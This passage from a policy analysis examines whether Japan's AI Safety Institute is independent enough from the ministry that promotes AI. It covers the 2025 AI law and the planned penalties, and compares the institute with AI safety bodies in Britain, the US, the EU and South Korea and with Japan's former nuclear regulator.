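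The staff's careers are tied directly to IPA and only indirectly to METI. Kazuaki Nimura, the institute's technology lead, also belongs to an engineering department at IPA, according to his biography in *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a presentation on responding to AI incidents. An employee like him may care about IPA's reputation but, unlike an official on loan from a ministry, has no ministry career to return to. According to the status report, limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make it hard to recruit specialists, whom private companies can pay more.

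Murakami spent more than twenty years at IBM Japan before joining the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. She became J-AISI's director in 2024 but has remained an executive officer at Sompo Japan. Since 2025 she has also been group chief data officer and an executive vice president of the parent company, Sompo Holdings.

Sompo is an insurer that uses AI but does not build the most capable models, so Murakami's posts there are a milder conflict of interest than a post at a developer would be. The conflict could still matter if J-AISI assessed a system that Sompo relied on, or advised the government on who should pay when AI causes damage. Rules like those for the NRA's commissioners would not exclude Murakami, since Sompo is an insurer, but would require her to get permission for her posts there.

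Her outside career also gives her some protection from METI, because an executive with another employer has less to lose by annoying the ministry than an official who expects a promotion from it. She has also had influence over government policy. The minutes of a joint meeting in February 2025, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), list her as deputy chair of the study group that considered AI legislation before the 2025 law. However, someone who helps to design a policy may later be slower to criticise it.

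### Promotion around the institute

METI has been explicit about why it wants a Japanese AI industry. In the presentation *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, Tsuruoka (2025), an official in METI's AI industry office, argued that Japan had failed to make its mark in the internet revolution and now had a growing "digital deficit". This deficit, the gap between what Japan pays foreigners for digital services and what it earns from them, reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Relying entirely on foreign AI could widen it.

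METI runs the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which helps Japanese developers obtain computing power to train foundation models, the large general models that other AI products run on. It also connects developers with companies that hold useful data and organises events where they can exchange knowledge. GENIAC began in February 2024, the same month as J-AISI.

GENIAC creates the clearest conflict with METI's interest in safety. If J-AISI found that a model from the programme gave dangerous help to criminals, METI would have to explain why it had supported the model, and officials who had chosen the developer might want a softer report. Even if nobody suppressed the finding, a request for another round of tests could delay it until after the product launch.

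But the models that worry the government most are foreign. Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks* reports that Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was among the models behind the government's concern about cyberattacks in June 2026. One expert advising the Cabinet Office thought Japan was unlikely to beat countries that were years ahead on foundation models and had far bigger budgets. METI has less reason to protect an American model than a Japanese one. It might even welcome a harsh report on a foreign competitor, which would be a bias in the opposite direction. However, Japanese companies want to use the best foreign models, and a ministry that wants them to adopt AI quickly would not welcome a report that discouraged them.

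IPA itself has become an investor. It put 100 billion yen into the chipmaker Rapidus in February 2026 and 150 billion in June, a total of about 1.6 billion dollars at the late-November exchange rate.

Rapidus makes chips, not AI models, so J-AISI does not test its products and the conflict is indirect. A safety report would hurt the investment only if it reduced the use of AI enough to lower demand for advanced chips, and for Rapidus's chips in particular. A single report from a small institute is very unlikely to do this.

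The more realistic concern is that IPA's managers may give J-AISI too little attention. Even if each of J-AISI's 30 staff cost 20 million yen a year, an invented but generous figure, the money invested in Rapidus would pay for all of them for more than 400 years. How that investment turns out will matter far more to METI's yearly evaluation of IPA than a guide to red teaming will. A president with limited time may neglect J-AISI without intending to harm it.

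### Evidence of steering

The available documents show that METI has several ways to influence J-AISI, but they do not establish that it has changed any of the institute's findings. Neither J-AISI's slides nor the status report's account of the institute's work and structure mentions such a case. This is weak reassurance, because a small institute would be unlikely to publicize a dispute with the ministry above its host agency. The slides show who reviews policies and projects, but not who approves a report before publication.

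J-AISI has also published little that METI would have had a strong motive to change. Its work in the year to March 2026 consisted mostly of guides, tools, surveys and joint exercises with institutes abroad. A ministry that wants companies to adopt AI has no obvious reason to object to a guide to using it safely. METI's restraint will be easier to judge once J-AISI regularly publishes results on named commercial models, especially Japanese ones.

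Developers may now have more influence over such results than METI does, because J-AISI cannot force them to provide a model. J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, and the April discussion paper envisages testing new products from companies with such agreements. A company that disliked a report could decline to cooperate the next time. This could lead to regulatory capture even if J-AISI left IPA.

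### The 2025 AI law

Parliament passed Japan's AI law, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, on 28 May 2025. It came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. The government argued that the law was needed because Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and because many people were worried about the risks.

The law set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. The headquarters can ask ministries for cooperation, and the law requires a national AI Basic Plan. According to a Cabinet Office summary from November 2025, businesses have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. But the law has no penalty for those that refuse.

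Article 16, which covers risks most directly, requires the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and respond with guidance, advice or other necessary measures. The April discussion paper proposes that J-AISI give technical help with these inquiries, for example on deepfakes and unfair treatment in hiring. The government could then advise a company to change its product, but neither J-AISI nor a minister could use the AI law to force it to.

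The 2025 law therefore gives one headquarters the job of promoting AI and responding to its risks. The Cabinet Office's AI policy office also promotes AI. Its July 2026 slides on AI policy call for "AI transformation" throughout society, with a focus on vertical AI (systems for one particular field) and physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots). Moving J-AISI from METI to the Cabinet Office would loosen its ties to GENIAC and Rapidus, but the institute would still answer to a minister with an interest in AI's growth.

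### From 30 staff towards 200

The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan promised to double J-AISI's staff immediately, with its British counterpart as the benchmark. In March 2026 J-AISI still reported about 30 staff, some of them part-time. The status report compares this with roughly 200 at the British institute. By July J-AISI had reorganised its six teams into three, for strategy, evaluation and security.

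Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a higher target of 200. She told Kimi Onoda, the minister in charge of AI policy, and Ryosei Akazawa, METI's minister, to gather people from industry, universities and every ministry. The Basic Plan names the Cabinet Office as the lead for strengthening J-AISI and lists METI next. METI will therefore share in deciding how the institute grows.

The LDP's AI subcommittee had issued its own emergency proposal on the institute on 19 December 2025. It said that developers around the world should commission J-AISI to test their most advanced models before release. J-AISI would at first rely on other agencies and private bodies for some of this work, and later do the testing itself. The party also wanted J-AISI to become better at evaluating AI's use in cyberattacks and cyberdefence.

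Testing models before release would be a large step up from writing guides, because developers could still fix a problem or hold the model back. But if developers commission the tests, they can choose when to ask for one and what to hand over. They might prefer an institute with a reputation for quick, lenient reviews.

The party proposed an early increase in staff from 30 to 60, using money from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. Every ministry would lend officials to J-AISI, and the ministries most involved in digital policy would lend several. The institute would also be able to pay experts more than civil servants earn.

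Higher pay would weaken the career tie by bringing in specialists who do not depend on a ministry for their next job. Loans would strengthen it, since 24 of the 60 staff would have a ministry to go back to if each of the 12 ministries on the council sent two officials. Few of them would come from METI, so its influence through careers would stay small, but several of the other ministries also want more AI in the industries they look after. Short loans would also bring back the rapid rotation that weakened NISA.

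The government revised the Basic Plan in July 2026, about seven months after adopting it. The draft, released on 19 June, put J-AISI at the centre of the government's response to AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*, the institute would evaluate the cyber abilities of AI models and work with developers and foreign governments to get access to the newest ones. The government would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix weaknesses quickly.

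A late or softened report from J-AISI on this task could do real damage, since attackers might find a weakness before the maker repaired it. In the same draft, the government also described early use of autonomous AI, which can set goals and carry out tasks without detailed human instructions, as directly tied to national strength. The government was asking for faster adoption of AI and closer monitoring of its dangers, and METI had a part in both.

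### The plan to add duties and penalties

By autumn 2026 the government had concluded that advice was not enough. A Cabinet Office working group on the legal system began discussing changes to the AI law on 28 October. At its second meeting, on 11 November, its secretariat proposed a duty to take safety measures, along with reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

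In its outline of 18 November, the working group added a larger role for J-AISI to the matters the law should cover. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) reports the group's reasons. Some companies, which the outline did not name, had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. The group also cited growing concern about cyberattacks, AI that behaves unexpectedly, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

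The outline proposes narrow regulation. It says that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan need not change its policy of promoting AI to become more competitive. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover most risks. New duties would apply only to providers of services capable enough to play a central part in serious harm, and the government might exempt systems whose specialised purpose makes them less dangerous. A company that only builds a regulated model into its own product would probably not have the same duties as the model's provider.

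On 27 November a government AI strategy panel outlined the draft bill, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on other press reports, describes how enforcement would work:

1. The provider of a covered service takes safety measures, such as blocking answers that would help with a cyberattack.
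2. It tells the government when it finds serious harm or a concrete risk of it, and answers requests for information.
3. If its measures are inadequate, the government recommends a correction.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation without a good reason, the government issues an order.
5. If it defies the order, or refuses a required report, it faces a penalty.

A company that failed to block dangerous answers would therefore have a chance to correct the problem before it faced any penalty. This suits a field in which nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards work, and it avoids punishing honest mistakes. But AI products spread quickly, and a model might have millions of users before the government finished its inquiry, made a recommendation and waited for a reply. A provider that complied at the last moment would face no penalty under this law for the harm done in the meantime.

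Much remained open at the end of November:

| Matter | What the drafts provide | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | High capability and enough users in Japan, including foreign services | The capability threshold, perhaps based on training compute, and the number of users |
| Incident reports | A duty to report serious harm | The deadline; the draft mentions 15 days and 72 hours, both from American state laws |
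| Inspections | No settled power to enter premises | Whether the government needs one, and how to limit it and protect trade secrets |
| Penalties | Only for defying an order or refusing a report | The type and amount |
| J-AISI | A larger role, possibly including technical inquiries | How large, and with what powers |
| Orders | The state issues them | Which minister or body acts for the state |

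The newspaper Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen (about 627,000 dollars), though the official text gives no figure. The working group's papers list a maximum fine of one million dollars under California's law. A fine of either size would mean little to the largest AI companies, but an order might still matter to them because of the publicity and because business customers are wary of a supplier that has defied a government.

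The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose duties before a service is released, and to limit incident reports mainly to cases of serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted foreign providers to face the same rules as domestic ones.

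The outline of 18 November matches these requests in covering foreign services, promising to respect trade secrets and seeking consistency with rules abroad. The requests were sensible, and a government drafting rules for an industry ought to listen to it, so the match does not prove undue influence. But the Cabinet Office did not publish the papers that OpenAI's Japanese arm and the Japanese developer Sakana AI submitted, so outsiders cannot compare those two companies' requests with the outline.

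The bill could make J-AISI less dependent on developers. If a provider had to answer the government's questions and J-AISI carried out the technical inquiry, the provider could no longer end the institute's work by withdrawing from a voluntary agreement. J-AISI would still not be a regulator unless the law let it issue orders itself, and the drafts give that power only to "the state".

Whether METI's role becomes a problem will depend largely on who acts for the state. If METI's minister issued the orders on the basis of J-AISI's inquiries, the arrangement would resemble NISA's, with one minister both regulating and promoting the industry. If the prime minister or the minister for AI policy issued them, METI could not block an order by itself, but it could still affect the inquiry through IPA's staff and budget. Nikkei expects the government to submit the bill to parliament's ordinary session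 in 2027, after a public consultation.

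## How do other governments house their AI safety bodies?

Like Japan, Britain, the United States and South Korea keep their AI safety institutes under ministries that promote the AI industry. The European Union's AI regulator is part of the European Commission's digital policy department. These bodies differ more in their legal powers than in their hosts. The British and American institutes test AI models and advise the government, as J-AISI does. In the EU and South Korea, the same organisation promotes AI and enforces the law on it, which is closer to the position of METI's minister before 2012.

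The table shows the arrangements at the end of November 2026. For a body within a larger organisation, the entries on its head and its publications assume that the host's normal chain of command applies.

| Body | Host, and its role in promoting AI | Power over firms | Who chooses the head | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wants wider use of AI to raise growth | None; testing is voluntary | DSIT | DSIT: £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | The institute, under DSIT |
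| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which supports the spread of American AI | None of its own | Commerce Department | Federal budget: $10 million a year | Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital directorate, which also supports European AI development | Can demand information and access to models, order changes and fine firms | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |
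| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), under the Ministry of Science and ICT, which fosters the AI industry | None of its own; the ministry enforces the law | ETRI, under the ministry | The ministry, through ETRI | ETRI, under the ministry |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry for industry | None | The ministry | Federal budget | The ministry |
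| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University, with support from the agency that develops the digital industry | None | The university | Public research funds | The university and the agency |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, through its programme to build up Indian AI | None | The ministry | The same programme | The ministry |

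### The 2025 renamings

The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the department was already describing advanced AI as a possible source of growth and productivity, and it wrote that the government was determined to seize the opportunity.

On 14 February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a shift from ethical AI towards security threats and crime, with a new team to study criminal misuse. According to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the defence and security trade association ADS, the government also promised that the institute would boost public confidence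 in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy".

Staff who are expected to reassure people may soften bad news. The British institute faces this risk because it aims to raise public confidence, and J-AISI would face it too if it aimed to ease public anxiety.

However, the new remit was not obviously easier on AI companies. The institute's May 2025 research agenda concentrated on the most serious risks and on giving policymakers scientific evidence about them, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). A finding that a model helps with cyberattacks is at least as awkward for its developer as a finding of bias.

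The renaming is better evidence of how easily a minister can change the institute's work. No statute sets out what the British institute must do, so Kyle could change its priorities by announcing new ones.

The American body also changed its name in 2025, and its remit changed more. President Joe Biden's administration had created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025), its host agency, described the new centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The centre could play that role without serving the industry, since any body that tests models without legal powers needs the cooperation of the companies that make them.

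The list of priorities that NIST (2026) presented in March of the following year is harder to reconcile with a safety mission. The centre's staff were to:

- support the spread of AI throughout the American economy;
- shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- track competition between the United States and China;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
- protect American AI from adversaries.

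Secure deployment is the only item that comes close to protecting the public, because the last item protects the technology from foreign rivals. J-AISI's proposed mission is also mostly about growth, but it includes preventing harm to people's lives and property.

A list on a slide may misrepresent a body's work, and the centre did continue to test models. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and agreed to help the government's purchasing agency assess AI systems. But the evaluation suited a government competing with China, so it is weak evidence that the centre could have published an equally prominent report on an American model.

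The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI. This second change is less informative about the centre itself, because a September executive order had required every executive branch agency to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer* mentions.

### The American centre's leaders and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose two heads for the centre within a few weeks. It first picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. While he was still joining, the department decided to appoint someone else, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It then chose Chris Fall, an Energy Department official during Donald Trump's first presidency. A Commerce spokesperson said Fall would ensure that "America leads the world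 in evaluating frontier AI models", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

Fall lasted three months. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman has stronger political backing than either predecessor because the Senate confirmed him as NIST's director in May, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). But he also runs the rest of NIST, so the centre gets only part of his attention.

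These changes show that the post has little protection, though they don't show that anyone interfered with a test. The law protects the NRA's commissioners against dismissal, whereas the Commerce Department could reverse its choice of Burns before he had settled into the job.

The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two presidential officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

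Two former officials later gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, saying the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources are anonymous, so the details are uncertain. But a White House official, a Commerce official and two former officials are unlikely to share a motive for inventing the story.

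Some critics fear that after the move the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The second argument has some force, since the centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of what the British institute receives. A body that can't afford enough specialists may miss a danger even if nobody tries to influence it.

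In either case, leaving the Commerce Department would not separate the centre from promotion, because its staff would answer to people at least as keen on American leadership in AI as Lutnick is. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep America ahead. Clayton had already argued against pausing AI development because other countries would carry on. Moving the centre from a ministry to the president's office would not give it the separation from the rest of the government that NAIIC wanted for Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima.

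### British money and access to the prime minister

Britain's AI Security Institute also changed leaders in 2026, but it is much better resourced. It reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, equal to almost two years of that funding. It did so partly to promote AI and its economic benefits, arguing that the country would benefit from AI only if businesses, public services and essential infrastructure could withstand new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

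But the same reasoning could later work against the institute. If a minister funds safety because it helps the economy, a report that slows the use of AI becomes harder to defend when budgets are tight.

The institute's leaders have had unusually good access to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages new data centres. She therefore worked on both safety and promotion. An adviser in that position can warn the prime minister about a dangerous model without going through DSIT, but she may also feel responsible for the success of the growth plans.

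Leung became the institute's vice-chair, and its directors stayed in contact with the prime minister. On 29 November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the prime minister's office published the next day. Such contact is useful if the host ministry tries to ignore a finding, but it depends on the prime minister's interest, and a successor could end it without changing any law.

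### Who can withhold a model

The British institute's access to models depends on developers as well as on DSIT. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse. The government's plans of October 2026 did not change this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies technology and society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers.

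A foreign government can apply pressure too. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The institute partly confirmed the report in a letter that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to a model called Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter and describes the talks that followed between the British government, the American government and the developers.

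On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them. Asked whether the institute would keep its access to them, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

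DSIT helped the institute in this dispute. An independent commission would have found it harder to raise the matter with the White House and would have had no trade or defence relationship to draw on. The same connections could also expose the institute to pressure if ministers wanted a gentler report to keep Washington or a large investor happy. There is no sign that they asked for one, but a private request would be hard to detect.

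Partnerships with developers bring similar risks. The AI Security Institute lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind among its main work. Its staff also get a close look at how companies develop their models, and they advise those companies on safety decisions. This probably improves its tests, since an outsider who sees only the finished product has to guess where it might fail. But an expert who has advised a company on its safeguards may be reluctant to report that they don't work.

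Many of the institute's senior people have worked in the industry. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and the research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hiring such people may help the institute avoid NISA's shortage of in-house specialists, but it also increases the risk of regulatory capture, and moving the institute out of DSIT would not change that risk.

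### Publishing unwelcome findings

In August and September 2026, the British institute published unwelcome findings about models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could have stopped cooperating, so this is good evidence that a testing body inside a ministry that promotes the industry can publish reports that powerful firms dislike.

It is weaker evidence that the institute can publish what its own ministry dislikes. Both companies are American, so DSIT had no national developer to protect. A bad test result would also have supported ministers' own argument, since Narayan told developers in his October speech not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. A harder test would be a report on a system that the government was introducing in public services, or on a model from Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

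Some of the institute's other findings complicate policy without embarrassing any particular ministry. Its researchers found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight models that anyone can download, had about the same cyber abilities as the leading closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that relies on a few companies to restrict dangerous abilities would prefer a longer gap.

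By contrast, the American centre stopped publishing its research, Associated Press reports, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

OpenAI's support is ambiguous. A company with good safeguards benefits from a credible tester, whose results customers may trust more than the company's own claims. A company might also prefer a small, friendly federal body to a regulator that could fine it.

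Political interference is only one possible explanation for the silence. The centre had lost staff as well as its permanent head. Test results can also contain details that would help an attacker, and the presence of intelligence and defence officials in the Super Intelligence Force may encourage secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

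Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right. A rule requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each test would not have prevented the staff shortage, but it would have forced someone to explain the missing reports. Publishing is also a matter of custom in Britain, so a later minister could end it in the same way.

Even a centre that published regularly would have an uncertain role. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, asked in the same Associated Press report what government testing was for if the companies also hired their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that companies can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it. A government body without legal powers can also lose access, as the British dispute showed, but it does not depend on the developer for income.

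### The European Commission as promoter and enforcer

The EU's AI Office is a regulator inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. It is part of the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, which also works to develop AI in Europe. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, about six months before the AI Act came into force, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

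The EU's AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the European Commission, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, and gives it sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. When the AI Office investigates a developer, the Commission is legally the investigator.

Those enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, roughly a thousand times the maximum newspapers have reported for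 Japan's draft law.

Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties to address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A decision under these rules could delay a product or make it much more expensive.

The European Commission proposes AI laws, supports the AI industry and decides whether to fine a developer. If the Convention on Nuclear Safety covered AI, the Commission would have difficulty showing the "effective separation" between regulation and promotion that the convention requires. The AI Act also set up bodies to advise the Commission. They may notice a bad decision, but the Commission still has the final say, just as METI's minister, who also received advice, had the final say on reactor licences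 in Japan.

A practical argument for this arrangement is that the AI Office also helps to produce guidelines and codes of practice, which tell companies how to meet the law's general requirements. People who have written a code know what a company's safety documents ought to contain, and engineers who examine those documents can see where the code is vague. Separating the two jobs would lose some of that knowledge, but a new agency could do both and leave promotion to the Commission.

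The Commission's interest in growth has affected the law more visibly than the law's enforcement. In November 2025 it proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, to delay obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect people's safety or rights. It said that technical standards and testing bodies might not be ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The amendments came into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028.

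The omnibus is mixed evidence of a promoter weakening safety rules. Companies cannot easily follow unfinished standards, and the Commission used the same proposal to centralise more enforcement in the AI Office. A separate regulator might also have asked for more time, but it would have had less reason than the Commission to worry about the cost to industry.

Funding may matter more in the next few years. Pour Demain, a policy research group, found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked too small for its enforcement work. According to Lawfare, the group recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An organisation that promotes the industry could keep the office weak by declining to expand it, without interfering in any case. But an ordinary dispute over the EU budget could cause the same shortage, and the enforcement powers are too new for anyone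 to tell from the office's decisions whether the organisation is weakening it.

### South Korea's single law for growth and safety

South Korea promotes and regulates AI under one statute, the AI Basic Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. The act supports the industry with research, data infrastructure and help for small firms, and it sets safety and transparency duties for some AI systems, according to the OECD (2026). In the English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the article on the AI Safety Institute comes just before a chapter on developing AI technology and fostering the industry.

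The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that the law gives the science minister the job of setting up, designating or running the institute. The institute predates the law. The government had announced that it would open in November 2024 within ETRI, a public research body, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. In this respect it resembles J-AISI.

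South Korea differs from Japan in that its science ministry has rules to enforce. The ministry also drafted the detailed regulations that determine much of what the act requires in practice. While its officials were working on them in April 2025, the minister reaffirmed that the government wanted to keep regulation to a minimum, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters. This is direct evidence of the preferences of a minister who promotes the industry, but it doesn't show that the final rules were too weak, because a light rule may be adequate for a minor risk.

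Korea partly separates testing from enforcement. The institute's researchers work in ETRI and the ministry applies the law, though both are under the same minister. In the EU, the AI Office tests models and enforces the rules itself. Korea's separation could let researchers report a technical finding without having to decide on a penalty, but it could also make it easier for the ministry to disregard the finding, especially if the public never saw it.

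At the opening ceremony, the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that the institute was not a regulatory agency and would make sure that AI companies met no obstacles to expanding abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*. He also hoped that the Korean law would be compatible with the EU's.

Testing can serve both of Kim's aims, because a Korean company that meets demanding safety standards at home will find it easier to sell in Europe. The aims conflict when a test reveals a serious fault in a Korean model that is about to go on sale overseas. South Korea has large AI developers of its own, including Naver and LG, so this conflict is more likely there than in Britain. Kim's statement is evidence of what the institute promised the industry, but it does not show that anyone has changed a finding.

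*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, recommends giving the institute a larger role. The law would authorise it to test AI systems already in use in important sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. The paper also recommends that South Korea stop using the computing power behind a model as a measure of risk, and replace much of the required paperwork with measurable results.

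Publishing test results would let outsiders check whether the ministry acted on them. But the proposal would also make the institute's evidence more important to the law while leaving the institute under the science minister. If tests replaced some of the paperwork, a ministry that wanted light regulation would have a stronger reason to care about their results.

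## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Published work on AI safety institutes rarely compares them with NISA, and people who compare AI with nuclear power are usually making a different point. David Robinson, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should copy the layers of safeguards used in nuclear plants and aviation, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He discusses how to build safe systems but not which minister should oversee them.

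The argument from NISA to AI safety institutes might run like this:

1. NISA's place inside METI made the public less safe.
2. AI safety institutes have similar ties to ministries that promote AI.
3. Those ministries would sometimes gain if an institute softened or delayed a finding.
4. A softened or delayed finding could lead to serious harm.
5. Taking the institute out of the ministry would prevent more harm than it caused.

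METI's interests plausibly explain why NISA opposed the 5-kilometre evacuation zone, but a weak law, resistance from TEPCO and a shortage of specialists better explain NISA's other failures.

J-AISI has ties to METI, though they are looser than NISA's. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office transferred the institute's new money to METI to pass on to IPA, according to the Cabinet Office's schedule. METI therefore handles this money but does not alone decide the amount. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's deputy director, also heads IPA's digital infrastructure centre. The government was aiming for 60 staff at the institute and planned to lend it about 13 officials for one or two years each, but they would come from several ministries.

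The other three claims depend on how AI differs from nuclear power.

### Foreign developers and METI's motives

NISA oversaw Japanese utilities whose reactors METI wanted to keep running. The planned changes to Japan's AI law seem aimed mostly at foreign companies. Press reports collected by Infobae mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. METI has much less reason to protect these companies' sales than it had to protect TEPCO's. This difference weakens the comparison more than any other.

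A government may still want investment from a foreign developer. On the day J-AISI signed its agreement with Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Takaichi. According to the Cabinet Office, she thanked Anthropic for working with J-AISI and helping start-ups, and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan, for example in a development base. This was not improper, but it made Anthropic both a partner in safety work and a possible investor. Unlike TEPCO, which could not move its reactors abroad, Anthropic can choose where to open its next office.

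METI also has Japanese projects to protect. When Takaichi told its minister in December 2025 to help find staff for J-AISI, she asked him to work with companies on a Japanese foundation model for robots and other physical AI. J-AISI plans to extend its tests to physical AI. If both plans go ahead, METI, which oversees the institute's host agency, will have helped create some of the models the institute tests.

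### Testing without the power to stop anything

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the first AI safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, cannot punish a developer or order it to pause. A minister who softened a J-AISI report would therefore only be weakening advice.

Several governments may also test the same AI model, so one institute may find a fault that another missed. At Fukushima Daiichi, no second regulator could close the plant. But few foreign institutes have much reason to examine Japanese products or answers in Japanese, so J-AISI would have less backup when it tested those.

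These differences make a softened finding less dangerous, but the lack of power also makes an institute's reputation more important. Unlike a nuclear regulator, which can close a plant even if the public distrusts it, an institute works by persuading people and can do very little if nobody believes it.

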